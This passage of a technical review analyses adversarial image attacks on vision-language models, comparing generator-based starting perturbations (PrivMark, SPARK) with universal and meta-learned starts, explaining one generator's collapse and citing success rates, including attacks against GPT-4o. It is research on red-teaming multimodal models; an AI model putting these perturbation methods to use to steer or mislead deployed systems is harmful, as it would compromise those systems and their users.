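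Retraining at 8/255 fixed the problem. The new generator alone reached 22.1% success, and starting PRAF-Attack from it raised success from 22.5% to 25.4% after 300 steps. This lead was smaller than at 16/255 and shrank to under two points after 600 steps. The tests of all three adaptations used the pattern as a finished attack. Nobody has tried starting an attack from a halved pattern, which would only need to point in a useful direction.

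### Why one generator collapsed

The two losses reward different kinds of movement. PrivMark's loss subtracts the hidden states of the original photograph, so it rewards only a shift H(x + δ) − H(x) that points along v, which is the same for every photograph. If a given pattern shifts the hidden states in roughly the same way on every photograph, one pattern will work for all of them, and there is little benefit in having a generator produce others.

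SPARK's loss pushes the perturbed image's vector toward the target's, so the shift it needs is roughly the target's vector minus the source's. An invented two-dimensional example shows how this affects a shared direction. Suppose a dog is at (1, 0), a bus at (0, 1) and a cup at (−1, −1), and dogs are matched to buses, buses to cups and cups to dogs.

| Pair | Shift needed |
|---|---|
| Dog to bus | (−1, 1) |
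| Bus to cup | (−1, −2) |
| Cup to dog | (2, 1) |
| Average | (0, 0) |

The average is zero because every class is a source once and a target once. This is true of any one-to-one matching, including SPARK's. A single pattern that helps one pair must therefore hurt another, at least to the extent that the encoders respond linearly.

Older experiments with universal perturbations fit this account. Park and colleagues computed universal perturbations towards one class, cats, from several random starts, and the patterns came out alike, even after they added a penalty for resemblance inside the network. Aiming at different targets, such as individual species of birds, did produce clearly different patterns. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) had already raised the concern that a generator with one goal would produce a single strong universal perturbation, and rewarded its generator for making the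 patterns in each batch different. PrivMark's generator had no such reward and probably needed none to produce starting perturbations, since a good one has no reason to differ from the others. In *VISOR++* (2025), a single universal image steers vision-language models nearly as well as steering vectors added inside them, which matches PrivMark's situation except that the image is not adapted to the photograph.

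Reading the source picture may give SPARK a further advantage. According to *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), a perturbation made for one image can weaken existing features, such as the edges of objects, while a universal one can only add traces of the target. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a generator that reads only the target picture and makes one pattern per target for use on any source. In the comparison by Shahgir and colleagues, AnyAttack succeeded on 0.4% of pairs and SPARK on 53.4%. The missing source picture alone can't explain a gap that large. Lu et al. also computed one pattern per target that ignores the source picture, and their patterns worked on more than half of unseen pictures against GPT-4o, though by a looser standard. The two generators also differ in training loss and design, and Shahgir and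 colleagues point out that they don't read the same inputs.

The account is an inference from two papers. Only PrivMark's starts contain a universal pattern by design, but the papers also differ in almost everything else. Shahgir and colleagues don't measure how similar SPARK's starts are to each other, so they may share more than the account predicts. Lu et al. found that one meta-learned start sped up attacks on many targets at least sixfold, which couldn't have happened if the useful directions for different targets simply cancelled.

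SPARK's start has been compared only with random ones. Testing a single universal perturbation, or a start learned with Reptile on the same pairs, would show how much of the 7.4-point gain requires a generator. A shared start takes far less computation to learn. By the printed algorithm, Lu et al. used about a million gradient evaluations to learn theirs, while training SPARK took about 33 million, plus the passes through the generator. For someone with fewer than a few hundred thousand images to process, a shared start that delivered half the gain could easily be the better choice.
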